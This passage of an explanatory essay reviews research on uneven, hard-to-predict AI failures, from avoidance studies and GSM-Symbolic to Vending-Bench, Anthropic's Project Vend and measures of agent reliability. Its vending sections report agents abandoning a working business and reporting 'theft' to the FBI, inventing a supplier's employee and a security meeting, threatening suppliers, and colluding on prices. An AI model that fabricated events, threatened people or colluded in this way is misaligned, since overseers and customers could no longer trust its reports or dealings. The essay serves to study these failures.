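The newer models also avoided far fewer questions. GPT-4 avoided almost none, and newer models got wrong much of what older ones had avoided. Zhou and colleagues measured this by dividing the number of incorrect answers by the number of incorrect and avoidant answers combined. Suppose an older model gets 40 questions out of 100 right, avoids 40 and gets 20 wrong. Its ratio is 20/60, or 33 per cent. If a newer model gets 70 right, avoids 2 and gets 28 wrong, its ratio is 28/30, or 93 per cent. The newer model is much more useful, but it also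 gives eight more wrong answers. In their data, the ratio rose steeply as models got larger.

Much of the older models' avoidance consisted of text that nobody could read as an answer, so it was not evidence of caution. When the newer models did avoid a question, they were more likely to explain that they did not know. But a user can see at once that gibberish is a failure, just as a physician could see that MYCIN had failed when it returned "unrecognized response", while a fluent wrong answer does not look like a failure. The models also did not avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones, so users could tell little about whether an answer was right from the fact that a model had given one.

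In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed people the models' answers and asked them to mark each as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure. Participants rarely accepted wrong answers to easy additions or to many of the anagrams, which are simple to check. On the other tasks they often judged wrong answers correct, even when they could tell that the question was hard. In most of these cases, the user would therefore carry on with the wrong answer and the failure would never become a breakdown.

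The study left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering, as leading models now do. In a companion document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples in which slightly later models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still failed at easy questions and rarely declined to answer hard ones. They call the examples anecdotal, and because they selected which ones to include, the collection shows that such failures still occurred in 2024 but not how often.

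### What people infer from a good answer

Besides judging how difficult a question is, people use what a language model has already got right to predict what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied these predictions using 16,347 questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and chemistry exams to logic puzzles. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate.

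For most pairs of questions chosen at random, seeing the answer to one did not change what people expected on the other. A right answer about a television sitcom, for example, did not affect their expectations about arithmetic. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds, and collected 18,972 judgements in all.

People's revisions followed regular patterns. The researchers trained BERT, a small and fairly old language model, to predict which pairs would change someone's estimate. Given one pair that had done so and one that had not, BERT distinguished them about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a simple formula that used only whether the first answer was right. BERT predicted that people would revise their estimate more often after a wrong answer (46 per cent) than after a right one (32 per cent). If a model failed an easy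 question, people tended to doubt it on hard ones too, but success on an easy question did little to raise their expectations.

Such rules work well enough for judging other people, since somebody who can do university physics can usually do school mathematics. Vafa and colleagues show how the same rules can make a better model do worse in practice. One model might answer arithmetic questions correctly and nothing else. A second model also answers questions on multivariable calculus, but fails on single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. Users of the first model soon learn that it can only do arithmetic, so they ask it nothing else and get no wrong answers. Users of the second see it handle the advanced questions and sensibly trust it with all three kinds. If they ask equal numbers of each, a third of the answers are wrong.

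To see whether real models have this problem, the researchers scored eight of them with a formula that rewards well-placed confidence:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here *y* is 1 if the model answers the question correctly and 0 if not, and *b* is a person's confidence, from 0 to 1, that it will answer correctly. The weight α is the importance of distrusting a wrong answer relative to trusting a right one. A person with confidence *b* expects to gain *b* by using the model and α × (1 − *b*) by not using it, so using it is worthwhile only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α). This threshold is 50 per cent when α = 1 and 99 per cent when α = 99, which would suit a question where a mistake would be very serious. The table gives average scores for five of the models, rescaled so that the maximum is 1.

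| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca (7 billion) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the lowest threshold and worst at the highest. This is probably because it gave people more right answers to generalise from, which also raised their confidence in the answers it got wrong.

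The reversal appears in these numbers but is very small. At the 99 per cent threshold, nearly all the weight falls on questions the model gets wrong, so the score is roughly the average distrust people would have in those answers. The scores imply that people would have been about 62 per cent confident in GPT-4's wrong answers and about 61 per cent in Alpaca's. So the evidence that people overtrust wrong answers from every model is much stronger than the evidence that they overtrust the best model most. These confidence levels are also BERT's estimates, and nobody in the study had to decide whether to use a model.

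The largest Llama-2 model worked out a quantity in economics but got a line of basic arithmetic wrong. It also tracked the positions of football players as they swapped places, but failed an almost identical puzzle. In both cases, participants who had seen the model's right answer became more confident that it would get the other question right.

### Consultants and the "jagged frontier"

Misplaced trust of this kind had already led professionals to wrong answers in an experiment at Boston Consulting Group. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) studied 758 of the firm's consultants, some working with GPT-4 and some without. On 18 realistic consulting tasks that the model could handle, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more, worked 25.1 per cent faster and produced work graders rated more than 40 per cent higher. Consultants of below-average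 skill improved on their own earlier scores by 43 per cent, and the rest by 17 per cent. But on one further task, those with the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, describes that task in One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*. The team wanted a problem that consultants could solve but that the model would answer wrongly and convincingly, and they struggled to devise one. Consultants working alone got it right 84 per cent of the time, while those using the model did so only 60 to 70 per cent of the time.

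The team deliberately looked for this failure, so the experiment doesn't measure how often consultants encounter similar ones. Adversarial images have the same limitation. But the experiment shows that skilled people can fail to notice where a model starts making errors, even in their own field and on a problem most of them could have solved without help.

The study also supplied the usual word for this unevenness, "jagged". Its "jagged technological frontier" separates tasks that AI does easily from others that look about as difficult but are beyond it. According to O'Toole's *Phrase* (2026), a note on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote of "jagged intelligence" in July 2024, giving the example of a model that wrongly answered whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Mollick pointed out the earlier phrase, and Karpathy replied that he might have come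 across it. *Jaggedness* now commonly means unevenness in a system's abilities compared with the usual human pattern.

### Five small kiwis

Researchers at Apple found a way to produce such failures on demand. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took a widely used set of school arithmetic problems and added remarks that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The question is how many kiwis he has.

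The size of a kiwi does not affect the count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason step by step, and Meta's much simpler Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis from Sunday's total, reducing it from 88 to 83, and answered 185.

Every model tested was substantially less accurate on problems altered in this way. The small model Phi-3-mini had the largest drop, of more than 65 per cent, and even o1-preview, among the strongest models of the time, declined considerably. The researchers also put eight solved versions of the same problem, without the irrelevant remark, before the question. These examples should have made it plain that the remark could be ignored, but most of the models they report on did no better. A few weaker models improved a great deal, which the researchers noted but did not explain.

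Smaller changes had smaller effects. The team turned 100 of the original problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Changing the names made less difference than changing the numbers, and adding steps to the calculation lowered accuracy further. Of 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than the middle of their range on the new versions, possibly because some of the original problems were in the training text. GPT-4o's accuracy barely fell when only names and numbers changed.

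Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models were imitating solutions from their training data instead of reasoning. Most exercises contain only the information needed to solve them, so a model that has learned from them will try to use every detail. For instance, the researchers noticed that models tended to multiply whenever a problem mentioned a discount.

If that is right, the kiwi failure is irregular but not especially incomprehensible. Nobody who had seen o1-mini solve harder problems would expect it, but a user who reads the model's working will find a line explaining that the small kiwis need to be subtracted. Someone who has seen a few such mistakes could probably predict the next one. A user looking at the altered panda image would find no comparable clue.

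Mirzadeh and colleagues say that nobody would expect such variation from a pupil who understood the mathematics, but they report no tests on pupils. Children learn that the numbers in an exercise are usually there for a reason, so some might well subtract the five small kiwis too.

### Old failures and newer models

All these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how a current model would handle Oliver's kiwis. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) that "puzzling, unhumanlike failures" have persisted as models have improved. She describes models that solve advanced mathematics but fail at primary-school problems, answer a question in one wording but not in another, or confidently summarise books that do not exist. She also quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who said in late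 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

However, her evidence is rather old. Her worked example is the kiwi problem, and she gives no failure rates for models released in 2026. She argues more convincingly that good test scores do not prove her wrong. A model may have seen the questions in training. GPT-4, for example, did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. A high score also does not show that the model could answer the same questions reworded. And a system can be right for a bad reason, like the network that learned to call skin lesions malignant when there was a ruler in the picture.

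Results from 2025 are mixed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews many of them. One group reported that models built for reasoning failed completely at puzzles beyond a certain complexity, though a critic disputed its methods. Another found that some models passed tests of a concept but could not apply it. However, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42. The problems were new, so the model could not have memorised the solutions.

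The gaps that researchers have named and measured tend to close quickly. When a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA appeared in late 2023, specialists with doctorates scored 65 per cent and the best model scored 39 per cent. Within about a year, the best models outscored the specialists. Margondai and colleagues find that models have repeatedly risen from well below expert level to match or pass it in one to two years.

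The gap has also narrowed on some questions that people find easy. GAIA, a set of questions designed to be simple for people and hard for AI, appeared in 2023. People scored 92 per cent on it, and GPT-4 with plug-ins scored 15 per cent. Margondai and colleagues report that agents built on language models have since improved substantially on it.

Progress on one test does not show that models are becoming less jagged in general. Designers of tests like GAIA look for tasks that people find easy and current models cannot do, so the first scores are bound to be low. Once a test is public, developers have a strong incentive to work on the weakness it measures, and they may make less progress on weaknesses that no test measures. Mitchell could therefore still be right that odd failures persist elsewhere, despite the progress on GAIA. Supporting her claim for current models would require repeating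 experiments like Zhou and colleagues' on them, using easy questions that no developer had prepared for.

### The objection that people are uneven too

People also have strange gaps in their abilities. A professor of mathematics may add up a restaurant bill wrongly, and a doctor who can recognise a rare disease may forget a patient's name. In trials of ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, people failed in 38 per cent of 13,405 attempts, although essentially every task was solvable by someone. So it may seem unfair to call a model's gaps irregular just because it has them.

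The objection is partly right. Zhou and colleagues found that models, like people, make more mistakes as questions get harder, which would not happen if human and model abilities had nothing in common. But people have had a lifetime to learn where other people's abilities are uneven. Mitchell writes in The Yale Review that a person who has one skill often has similar ones, but that this does not hold for AI systems. This matters for the 1986 claim because a failure is irregular only relative to what someone expects, and users base their expectations on people.

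People and models also differ in how much warning they give. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which language models, when asked how sure they were, mostly gave figures between 80 and 100 per cent whether or not they were right. Human experts are also overconfident at times, but Margondai and colleagues argue that experts usually know where their competence ends. When a colleague admits to being unsure about a question, a gap in their ability is less surprising.

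A simple experiment could test the objection. Vafa and colleagues asked participants to predict a model's other answers after seeing one. Researchers could ask the same participants to predict another person's answers to the same questions in the same way. If their predictions were just as bad, jaggedness would not be peculiar to models. If their predictions were much better, that would confirm that people mispredict models because they apply rules about people to something that does not follow them.

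### Whether the remaining gaps are harder to expect

As developers fix the failures that people know about, users should meet fewer surprises, but each remaining failure may be more surprising. Suppose a model fails at 200 of 1,000 easy questions. Of these, 150 are of kinds that users have learned to check, such as comparing decimals, and the other 50 are unexpected. Its successor fails at only 30, of which 25 are unexpected. Users of the new model meet half as many unexpected failures, but the share of failures that are unexpected has risen from a quarter to five sixths, and much of what users had learned about the old model no longer helps them.

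The experiments give some reason to think that real models have moved this way. GPT-4 improved mostly on harder questions, and people who see a model succeed become more confident that it will answer related questions correctly, including some that it will get wrong. Rarer failures also make people less watchful, as Bainbridge warned about control rooms and the safety operator's behaviour in Tempe suggests. But none of the studies followed the same users from one model to the next, so nobody has observed users becoming more surprised.

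Progress could also make failures easier to predict if it eliminated errors on whole classes of questions instead of making errors less frequent everywhere. GPT-4's results in science came close to this. A user who knew about them could have trusted the model with easy science questions and checked only its answers to hard ones, but could not safely have done the same with geography.

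## Language models left to run a shop

A chatbot that gets an easy question wrong can start afresh on the next one, but an agent has to continue from whatever it has just done, so one mistake can affect hundreds of later decisions. Running a vending machine is a good task for studying this because no single part of it is hard.

### A simulated vending business

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and paid a daily fee of $2. It could search the web, send and read emails, check its bank balance and storeroom, and keep notes. For physical work, such as filling the machine or collecting cash, it had to give instructions to a second program, the *sub-agent*.

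The agent ordered stock by emailing wholesalers. GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies, using information about real companies. A formula calculated each day's sales from prices, product range, season, weather and day of the week.

Each action moved the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours, and the agent could also skip to the next morning. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs took five to ten hours of real time. The agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of its history and had to look up anything older in its notes. Its score was its net worth at the end, counting cash and unsold stock at the wholesale price.

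Backlund and Petersson planned five runs for each model. They also had one person do the job for five hours, with the same tools and no preparation.

| | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Mean units sold | Fewest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| One person | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 0 |
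| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 108 |

On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with more than twice the person's net worth. In its best run it tracked its bestsellers and worked out that weekends were busier, which the person never noticed. But it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, and in at least one it sold nothing at all. Someone who had watched only the best run would not have expected these failures. The person thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they repeated the job, but a single human run cannot show how much human results vary.

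### From a late delivery to the FBI

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. It collapsed in stages:

1. The agent treated an order as delivered before it had arrived. It told the sub-agent to stock the machine, which failed because the goods were not there.
2. It also got a rule wrong. It assumed that the business would fail after ten days without sales, when the actual condition was ten days without paying the fee.
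3. It searched for emergency contacts, emailed executives who did not exist and announced that the business was closing because of "complete system failure".
4. The simulation kept charging $2 a day. The agent described this as theft and addressed a report to the FBI's cybercrime division.
5. An automatic message kept telling it to continue. It replied that the business was dead and that only the police could deal with the matter. Later replies cited the laws of physics, and the last one was empty.

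In one of these messages, the agent listed $24 as stolen and $476 as "under attack", though the $476 would have paid the fee for another 238 days. Backlund and Petersson point out that a person could have recovered by waiting for the email confirming delivery or checking the storeroom again later.

Many other collapses began in the same way, with an agent trying to stock goods on the morning of their expected delivery date, although deliveries could come later in the day. What happened next varied widely. In one run, o3-mini began writing its commands as ordinary text, so none took effect for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave up, claiming to be down to its last few dollars when it had about half its money left. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its payment and threatened legal action every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

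One run of Gemini 2.0 Flash did recover. After hundreds of useless messages, the agent noticed that a delivery email had arrived after its failed attempt to restock, and it started selling again.

The first mistake is therefore quite regular. Anyone who had read a few of these transcripts could predict it, and a designer might prevent it by adding a delivery time to the supplier's email. But the agents then acted irregularly, in ways nobody could have guessed from the mistake.

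### Whether the agents ran out of memory

Backlund and Petersson concluded that long inputs alone could not explain the collapses. They tested whether the agents lost track of the business once their 30,000-token memory was full by comparing the day each model's memory filled with the day it stopped selling. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory filled on day 51 on average, but it continued selling until day 102. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped on day 8, more than three weeks before its memory was full.

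The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 but did not fill its memory until day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. Even that would not prove that full memory caused the models to stop selling, since an agent that does more in each simulated day will tend to both fill its memory and stop selling earlier.

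Another of Backlund and Petersson's experiments gives stronger evidence that the failures did not come from too little memory. They gave GPT-4o mini memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with more memory. The transcripts also suggest that forgetting was not the cause, since the first mistake usually concerned a recent email. But Backlund and Petersson do not explain why the models so rarely went back to check whether the goods had arrived.

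### A real shop in an office

Andon Labs, the company behind the simulation, then helped Anthropic try the job with real goods. *Project Vend* put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and chatted with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs staff stocked the shop and played the wholesaler.

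The shop lost money, mostly for reasons that are easy to understand. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. It priced tungsten cubes, which had become an office joke, without looking up their cost, and sold them at a loss. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free.

It also gave discounts to people who asked for them. One employee questioned the point of a staff discount when almost every customer worked for Anthropic. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

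Anthropic suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests, and that it lacked proper tools for tracking customers. The employees could predict what the agent would do without this explanation, because they had learned that asking worked, and they kept asking. This limited imitation of a shopkeeper failed in a regular way that its users understood well enough to exploit.

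### The agent that claimed to be a person

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*.

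The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security team. It then recorded in its notes a meeting with the team that never took place. According to the notes, someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. Claudius repeated this story to employees and went back to running the shop.

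Anthropic could not say what had set this off or how the agent had recovered. It noted that parts of the set-up were misleading, such as instructions that referred to email when Claudius was using the messaging service Slack. But Anthropic did not claim that this was the cause, and the same instructions plainly described Claudius as a digital agent.

This is very close to what Winograd and Flores predicted. The shop's ordinary mistakes gave no sign that the agent would claim to have a body, and Anthropic describes its employees as baffled. Even with the agent's messages and notes, its makers could not explain the failure later. McCarthy, by contrast, could identify the concept that MYCIN lacked. Claudius also gave its own explanation, which was false, and a customer who believed it would have understood the agent less well than before.

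This was one episode in one shop, and many customers were deliberately trying to make the agent misbehave. Anthropic did not treat it as typical of how agents behave.

### A better-run shop

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes the next phase, in which the company switched the agent to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The company also gave it customer-tracking software, a web browser and an inventory system that showed what each item had cost. The shop opened branches in New York and London, and it became rare for it to lose money in a given week.

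According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that required the agent to research the price and delivery time before replying to a customer's request for a new product. The agent then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic.

Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and free items by half, but the new agent tripled the number of refunds. It also approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thought the shop might have become profitable in spite of its chief executive, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeping agent and had many of the same blind spots.

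So much changed at once that it is hard to tell how much each change contributed. By then, customers had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, and they found other weaknesses instead. The agents agreed to a contract fixing a price for onions in January, until an employee told them that an American law of 1958 bans such contracts. Claudius offered someone a job as a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. It also declared an employee called Mihir to be the chief executive, after a colleague claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for the name "Big Dawg", which Mihir had suggested. Each failure is easy to understand afterwards, but someone preparing the shop would have struggled to anticipate them all.

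### Newer models and larger balances

The current version of the simulation, described on Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the final balance, averaged over five runs. In February 2026, Futurism reported averages of just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 and just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro, again from a starting balance of $500. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, but nobody has earned that much in a run.

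Newer models have competed against one another, running vending machines on the same street. In Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The agents tried to coordinate prices by email, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum price it had proposed. Balances earned against rivals are not directly comparable with those earned alone, so these figures do not show how far models improved between February and August.

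Some newer models did worse than their predecessors. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, a 2026 post by Andon Labs, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 earned less than Opus 4.7. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so its memory filled faster and it had to condense its records more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects it lost useful information each time. At a lower reasoning setting it did much better, though still not as well as Opus 4.7. Memory may therefore matter more for this model than it seemed to in the 2025 collapses.

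An average balance can also hide a run that collapsed. Four runs that end with $10,000 and one that ends with nothing average $8,000. *AutoVend* (2026), which presents a related test with several vending sites, notes more generally that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. The 2026 averages show that the best models can usually keep a simulated business profitable for a year, but they don't show how often a run still collapses like the one in which the model wrote to the FBI.

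### Two agents that succeed 70 per cent of the time

Researchers have to give an agent the same task several times to measure irregularity. Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks many times and succeed in 70 per cent of attempts. Agent A always succeeds at the same seven tasks and fails at the other three, while Agent B has a 70 per cent chance of success on each attempt at any task.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference with a score they call *outcome consistency*. If *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, then for that task:

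consistency = (2p − 1)²

Each task's score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The researchers average these scores over all the tasks.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide an agent's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the systematic part of the agent's error, the distance between its average result and the right one. *Variance* is the part that changes from run to run. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error, so it is 0 when every mistake is systematic and 1 when none is. Hägele and colleagues use several versions of this division. The simplest one for this example counts a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and squares the differences. If the agent succeeds at a task with probability p, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 −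 p).

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 70% | 70% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.16 |
| Error, summed over ten tasks | 3 | 3 |
| Systematic part (bias²) | 3 | 0.9 |
| Varying part (variance) | 0 | 2.1 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.7 |
| Chance of five successes in a row at a randomly chosen task | 70% | 17% |

A user can learn which three tasks not to give agent A, but no such list exists for agent B, and one good result is little evidence that its next attempt will succeed.

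### Consistency, robustness and predictability

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 tasks from GAIA and 26 from τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service. Each agent attempted every task five times.

Besides consistency, they measured *robustness* by changing the conditions. They reworded the instructions, made some tools fail or altered the format of the data, then divided the new success rate by the original one. An agent that drops from 70 to 56 per cent scores 0.8. They measured *predictability* by asking the agent how confident it was after each task, on a scale from 0 to 1:

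predictability = 1 − average of (confidence − result)²

If agents A and B both reported a confidence of 0.7 every time, each would score 0.79. Their confidence would match their success rate but would not help anyone pick out the failures. Agent A could score a perfect 1 by reporting 0 for the three tasks it always fails and 1 for the rest. To do the same, agent B would have to notice after each attempt whether it had failed.

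Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, while success rates rose much faster. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Consistency remained low, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Most models coped well when tools failed, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions. Newer models' confidence matched their overall success rate more closely, but on GAIA they were no better than older models at telling their successes from their failures.

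*New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of an earlier draft, gave outcome consistency scores of 30 to 75 per cent. That range may be wrong because, according to the published version, readers found a mistake in an earlier calculation of consistency. Five attempts per task is also a small sample for this formula. By chance alone, agent B would succeed four or five times on some tasks, and its expected score would be about 0.33 instead of 0.16.

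A reviewer on PREreview recommends the work but criticises how it combines the measures. The reviewer argues that equal weighting suits no particular use, and that combining measures that rise and fall together may count the same strength twice. The reviewer also doubts that a model's stated confidence is a good guide to its uncertainty.

Rabanser and colleagues answer a more basic objection, that reliability needs no separate attention once agents almost always succeed. They agree that an agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent. But they think that in unsupervised work where mistakes are serious, unpredictable failures would stop mattering only at success rates of 99.9 to 99.999 per cent, and they doubt that current agents are on course for that. They admit that extending their results in a straight line would give full reliability in about three years, but they expect each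 further reduction in failures to be as hard as the last.

### Longer reasoning and more varied mistakes

Hägele and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family tasks that included science questions and software repairs, and sampled at least 30 answers to most questions. As the models reasoned longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error varied from run to run.

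Hard questions also take more reasoning, so the researchers compared answers to the same question. Answers that took more reasoning than usual were about as accurate as those that took less, but their mistakes varied more. This fits the vending runs, where agents that began with the same mistake had very different outcomes.

The mistakes of larger Qwen3 models were more systematic on easy questions and more varied on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear. Based on results like these, Hägele and colleagues expect very capable AI to fail sometimes in ways that resemble industrial accidents, and less often by steadily pursuing the wrong goal.

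A rise in error-incoherence can be misleading, however, because the measure is a share of total error, not an amount. If agent B improved from 70 to 90 per cent on every task, its error-incoherence would rise from 0.7 to 0.9, even though its variance would fall by more than half. A model can therefore score as more incoherent while its users see fewer erratic failures.

The division also requires a right answer to measure bias against, and a shop has no single correct way of doing business, so it applies only loosely to Claudius. Its discounts look systematic, since they always favoured the customer. Claudius claimed to be a person once, and one month of data is too little to tell whether the same agent would have made the claim again.

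## Forecasting where a model will fail

Some failures vary from run to run, but many depend more on the task. These may look irregular only because people judge tasks by the wrong features. If so, someone who measured the right features could forecast which questions a model will get wrong, and Winograd and Flores's prediction would hold only for people without those measurements. To test this, researchers have to make their forecasts before the model answers, because people can find a pattern in almost any list of errors afterwards.

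### A small network with known parts

Researchers rarely know which intermediate results a large language model needs for an answer, or whether it computes them. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, avoided this problem by training small networks on an invented game with two layers. In each round, the network reads four records, each of which puts a weight into one of five slots. The lower layer of the game consists of adding up the weights in each slot. The upper layer uses only the total in slot 1, which controls a hidden switch.

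| Total in slot 1 (twelfths) | Category | Effect on the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 12 or less | Low | Turns it off |
| 13 to 23 | Middle | Leaves it as it was |
| 24 or more | High | Turns it on |

When the switch is off, the next round's category is low, middle or high with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. When it is on, the probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The network has to output the right probabilities after every round, and in the basic version it isn't given the totals during training. It has to work out each round's category from the records and keep track of whether the switch is on, sometimes through a long run of middle rounds.

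Tsiokos then fitted a simple program, or *probe*, to read the slot totals from the network's internal state. Before the network's training, the probe got the slot 1 total right on 26 to 37 per cent of boards (a board is one round's records). After training, it got 97 to 98 per cent right. For the other four slots, which the predictions never need, its accuracy fell from 24–37 per cent to 5–10 per cent. A more flexible probe still recovered those totals about 38 per cent of the time, so Tsiokos concludes that they had become harder to read rather than lost. The network had learned the lower layer unevenly, according to what the upper layer required.

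The predictions were uneven too. On ordinary sequences of boards, the average error was less than a thirtieth of the limit Tsiokos had set. On sequences he built to test memory, the worst predictions were off by about 0.25, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and correct probabilities. The game's two sets of probabilities are exactly 0.25 apart by the same measure, so at its worst each network was about as wrong as if it had used the probabilities for the wrong switch position.

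Tsiokos also tested three later networks on all 24,435 possible sets of totals and counted *misreads*, cases where a network's predictions fitted a wrong category better than the right one. Of the 473 misreads, 433 had slot 1 totals of 11 to 13 or 23 to 25, which are beside the cut-offs. Only 930 boards, or 4 per cent, have such totals. Someone who knew the cut-offs would therefore know where to look for failures that would seem irregular to someone who knew only the average error. But the networks misread only 6, 9 and 31 per cent of these boards, so the cut-offs help to predict where failures are likely but not which boards will fail.

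Further experiments changed one thing at a time to look for causes. Some used networks that Tsiokos had also trained to output the totals, and others used networks that received the exact totals as input.

| Change | Misreads without it (three networks) | Misreads with it |
|---|---|---|
| Feed the network's own totals into its prediction | 331, 725, 637 | 117, 43, 39 |
| Supply exact totals as separate on-off inputs instead of as numbers | 317, 121, 10 | 0, 0, 2 |
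| Train on the true probabilities instead of on single outcomes | 58, 328, 87 | 2, 1, 149 |

A network can compute a useful quantity without using it properly, or receive it in a form that makes mistakes more likely. It can also lose the ability to compute the quantity during further training. Tsiokos took a component that calculated every total correctly and continued training it on the predictions alone. After one training step, it calculated the total correctly in only 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 test cases in the three networks.

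These causes explain only part of the networks' unevenness. Tsiokos examined 162 sequences closely and found 42 with errors above his limit. In 20 of the 42, the network had also misread the current board, and in three its memory seemed to be at fault, but he could not explain the other 19. Some networks that received exact totals still failed his tests.

Tsiokos trained only three networks for each condition, each with about 40,000 parameters, and all of them played versions of the same game. He calls whether larger systems behave similarly "a test to run". He also developed the theory that inspired the game's layers, although the measurements do not depend on it. The experiment shows that jagged failures can have identifiable causes, at least when the experimenter knows which quantity matters. Nobody has a list of the quantities that matter when a language model answers a legal question.

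### Rating what a question demands

Forecasters can measure the questions without knowing what happens inside the model. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, developed a method for doing this with 15 language models and 16,108 questions from 63 tasks:

1. They rate what each question demands on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning and picking out relevant information. Five cover fields of knowledge, one measures how unusual the question is, and one reflects how long a competent person would need for it. A separate figure records how hard the answer is to guess.
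2. They give a model the questions and plot its success rate at each level of a scale. At each level they use only questions that demand no more than that on any other scale, which makes it likelier that a failure comes from the demand they are studying.
3. They fit a curve to the success rates. The model's *ability* on that scale is the level at which it has a 50 per cent chance of success.
4. They train a simple statistical program on the ratings and the model's results. Given the ratings of a new question, it estimates the model's chance of answering correctly.

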